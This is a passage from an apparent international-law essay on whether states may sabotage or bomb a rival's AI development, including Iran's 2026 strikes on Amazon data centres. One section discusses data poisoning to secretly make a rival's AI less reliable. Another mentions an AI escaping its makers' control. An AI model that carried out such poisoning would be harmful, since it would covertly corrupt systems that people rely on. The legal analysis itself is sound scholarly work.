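The Critical designation is useful evidence of capability but a poor closing event. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later, and the announcement did not make data centres any harder to bomb. The March 2028 target looks more like a reactor starting up. If an automated researcher sped up progress beyond anyone's power to respond, rivals would have to act before it arrived, and on Schmitt's reasoning they would have to wait until shortly before then. But the company might meet its target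 early, late or never, and foreigners might find out months afterwards. The company also decides what counts as meeting the target, and it would probably stop publishing its targets if air forces began to plan around them.

Independent testing would help, but A could not yet rely on it. METR, an American nonprofit, estimates the length of tasks an AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it published conflicting estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that they were not robust. A could cite the higher estimate and B the lower one.

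METR could at least test the model, whereas A's intelligence officers would probably be judging one they had never used, for ministers who had already shown which answer they preferred. Experts disagreed about Iran's intentions in 2025, but they could agree on how to compare amounts of uranium.

### Sabotage, necessity and authorisation

A could avoid the argument about imminence by keeping its actions below the level of force. Corn and Jensen consider data poisoning, corrupting the data an AI learns from so that it gives wrong results. They think this would probably not be a use of force, in which case A would not have to claim self-defence. They describe similar older operations, including rigged software that the United States passed to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s and that eventually led to a major pipeline disaster. They also mention Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges.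 Many lawyers call it a use of force, but Corn and Jensen know of no state that has done so. They say they are not recommending sabotage.

The rule against intervention is a bigger obstacle for A. It forbids a state from coercing another on matters the other is free to decide. Corn and Jensen think a carefully designed operation could avoid breaking the rule, depending largely on the saboteur's aim. A might stay within it if it only wanted to slow the company down, but trying to make B give up advanced AI would be an attempt to dictate national policy, which is close to their description of coercion. A could not easily excuse a breach as a countermeasure, an unlawful act in response to another state's wrong, because in their view a state usually commits no wrong by developing AI.

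If A fears that the company will lose control of its AI, data poisoning could also bring on that accident by secretly making the AI less reliable. Burning out the chips would avoid this problem, but physical damage makes lawyers much more likely to call the operation a use of force.

Acting covertly would not make any of this lawful. It might let A avoid a public argument, as Israel did after its strike on the Syrian reactor in 2007, but Israel's silence depended on Syria playing down the raid. A company whose customers suddenly lost their services would find it hard to play down an attack.

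Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus Ad Bellum Necessity*, go much further and would let an AI authorise force against a latent threat, long before any attack is imminent. Ordinarily a state cannot call force its last resort years ahead, because it still has time to try other things. Grimal and Pollard would apply the last-resort requirement at the moment when the threat would materialise. If an AI calculated in 2021 that a state would face a grave attack in 2029, it could forecast whether force would be the last resort then and, if so, authorise it at once. They compare this to a chess program that calculates through to the endgame. They concede that lawyers do not generally regard such early force as lawful today.

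The proposal would not help A, because A cannot see the company's plans or next year's discoveries the way a chess program can see the whole board. The proposal also uses AI as the adviser rather than treating it as the target. If A had an AI that could reliably predict B's conduct eight years ahead, A would probably not be falling behind.

A plea of necessity fits the fear of an accident better than self-defence does, because it requires a danger but no attacker. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles allow a state to excuse a breach of its obligations if it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. A state that contributed to the danger cannot use the plea, which could prevent A from relying on it if A were racing to build the same technology.

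The Commission's examples of necessity include Britain's 1967 bombing of the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian oil tanker that had run aground off the English coast, outside British waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil after other measures failed, and no state protested. But an abandoned ship is very different from a working data centre on another state's soil, and the Commission ruled out necessity as an excuse for breaching a peremptory norm. The ban on force is such a norm, at least in its central part, so A could not use the plea to excuse an air raid. A might use it to excuse sabotage that broke the rule against intervention, if it had tried everything else.

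The International Court has been more flexible about timing in this area. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, it said that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was already certain and inevitable. But the Court rejected Hungary's plea because the dangers Hungary feared were too uncertain. A would face the same objection, since a 5 per cent monthly chance of losing a window is far from certainty that a disaster will follow.

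The Security Council could reasonably treat an AI that might escape its makers' control as a threat to the peace and authorise force. But the leading developers are in the United States and China, which can each veto a resolution. The Council could therefore act against a project in a weak country with no ally among the permanent members, but is unlikely to act against the most advanced projects. Force can also be lawful if the state where it is used consents, which Corn and Jensen list among the exceptions to the ban on force. Article XII of the draft treaty on superintelligence is meant to secure this consent among the treaty's members, but if B never joined, A would need another justification.

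### Why Iran struck Amazon's data centres

Iran has already attacked commercial data centres, the first time anyone had deliberately done so in war, according to The Intercept. Its Revolutionary Guards sent Shahed 136 drones against two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, according to Just Security. A drone that landed nearby apparently damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) dates the attacks to 2 March. The resulting fires and power cuts disrupted banking, payments and food deliveries across the region. In September Amazon still could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its three zones in the Emirates (The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*).

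Iranian state television said the Guards had acted "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. According to Hickey and colleagues, Iran argued that the American military had used the centres for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Iran did not say it was trying to stop the development of AI. The buildings were cloud-computing sites, and Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* notes that AI data centres tend to be far larger. On 5 March American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran. An Iranian news agency then listed dozens of other facilities in the region, including some owned by Microsoft and Google, as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure".

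In April the Iranian armed forces came closer to A's situation when they released a video naming Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi AI campus, as a possible target. But Iran was at war at the time, and the campus is close to Al Dhafra Air Base. In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's site in Bahrain with cruise missiles in response to American strikes on Iran's unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant, as AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* reported. Nobody had independently confirmed the attack. By the Guards' account it was a reprisal, which is generally unlawful, and Amazon had not carried out the strikes on Darkhovin.

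In Resolution 2817, the Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours and affirmed the neighbours' right to defend themselves (Better World Campaign, *Understanding Article 51 and the Security Council Vote Against Iran*).

Klonowska and Schmitt asked only whether the data centres were lawful targets in a war, not whether Iran had a right to use force. An army may attack a building if its use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. They found no public evidence that any army was using the Amazon sites. American rules generally require contractors to keep government data in the United States unless an official permits otherwise, although forces in the region might have used nearby computers to run AI with less delay. An attacker must also establish a building's role before bombing it, so Iran could not lawfully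 strike the centres to find out what they did.

These wartime rules could cover an AI developer much more easily than the last-window test could. The Intercept gives the example of an $11 billion Amazon data centre in Indiana that helped build Claude. Klonowska and Schmitt write that having trained a model in the past would not be enough to make such a site a lawful target. But Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that a site could become a target if it is currently training a model for use in military operations.

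Even then, the attacker would have to consider the civilians who depended on the site. Lawyers disagree about how much weight to give the civilian part of a shared building. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as military, while the International Committee of the Red Cross would weigh the damage to civilian servers against the military gain. The two views might therefore lead to different conclusions about whether a state could lawfully bomb a data centre used by both an army and a country's banks.

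None of these rules gives A a right to start a war with B. But if the two were already fighting, A would have to show that B's forces were using the data centre, not that B planned another attack or that A's chance to strike was about to pass. Such use is much easier to prove than a bid for world domination.
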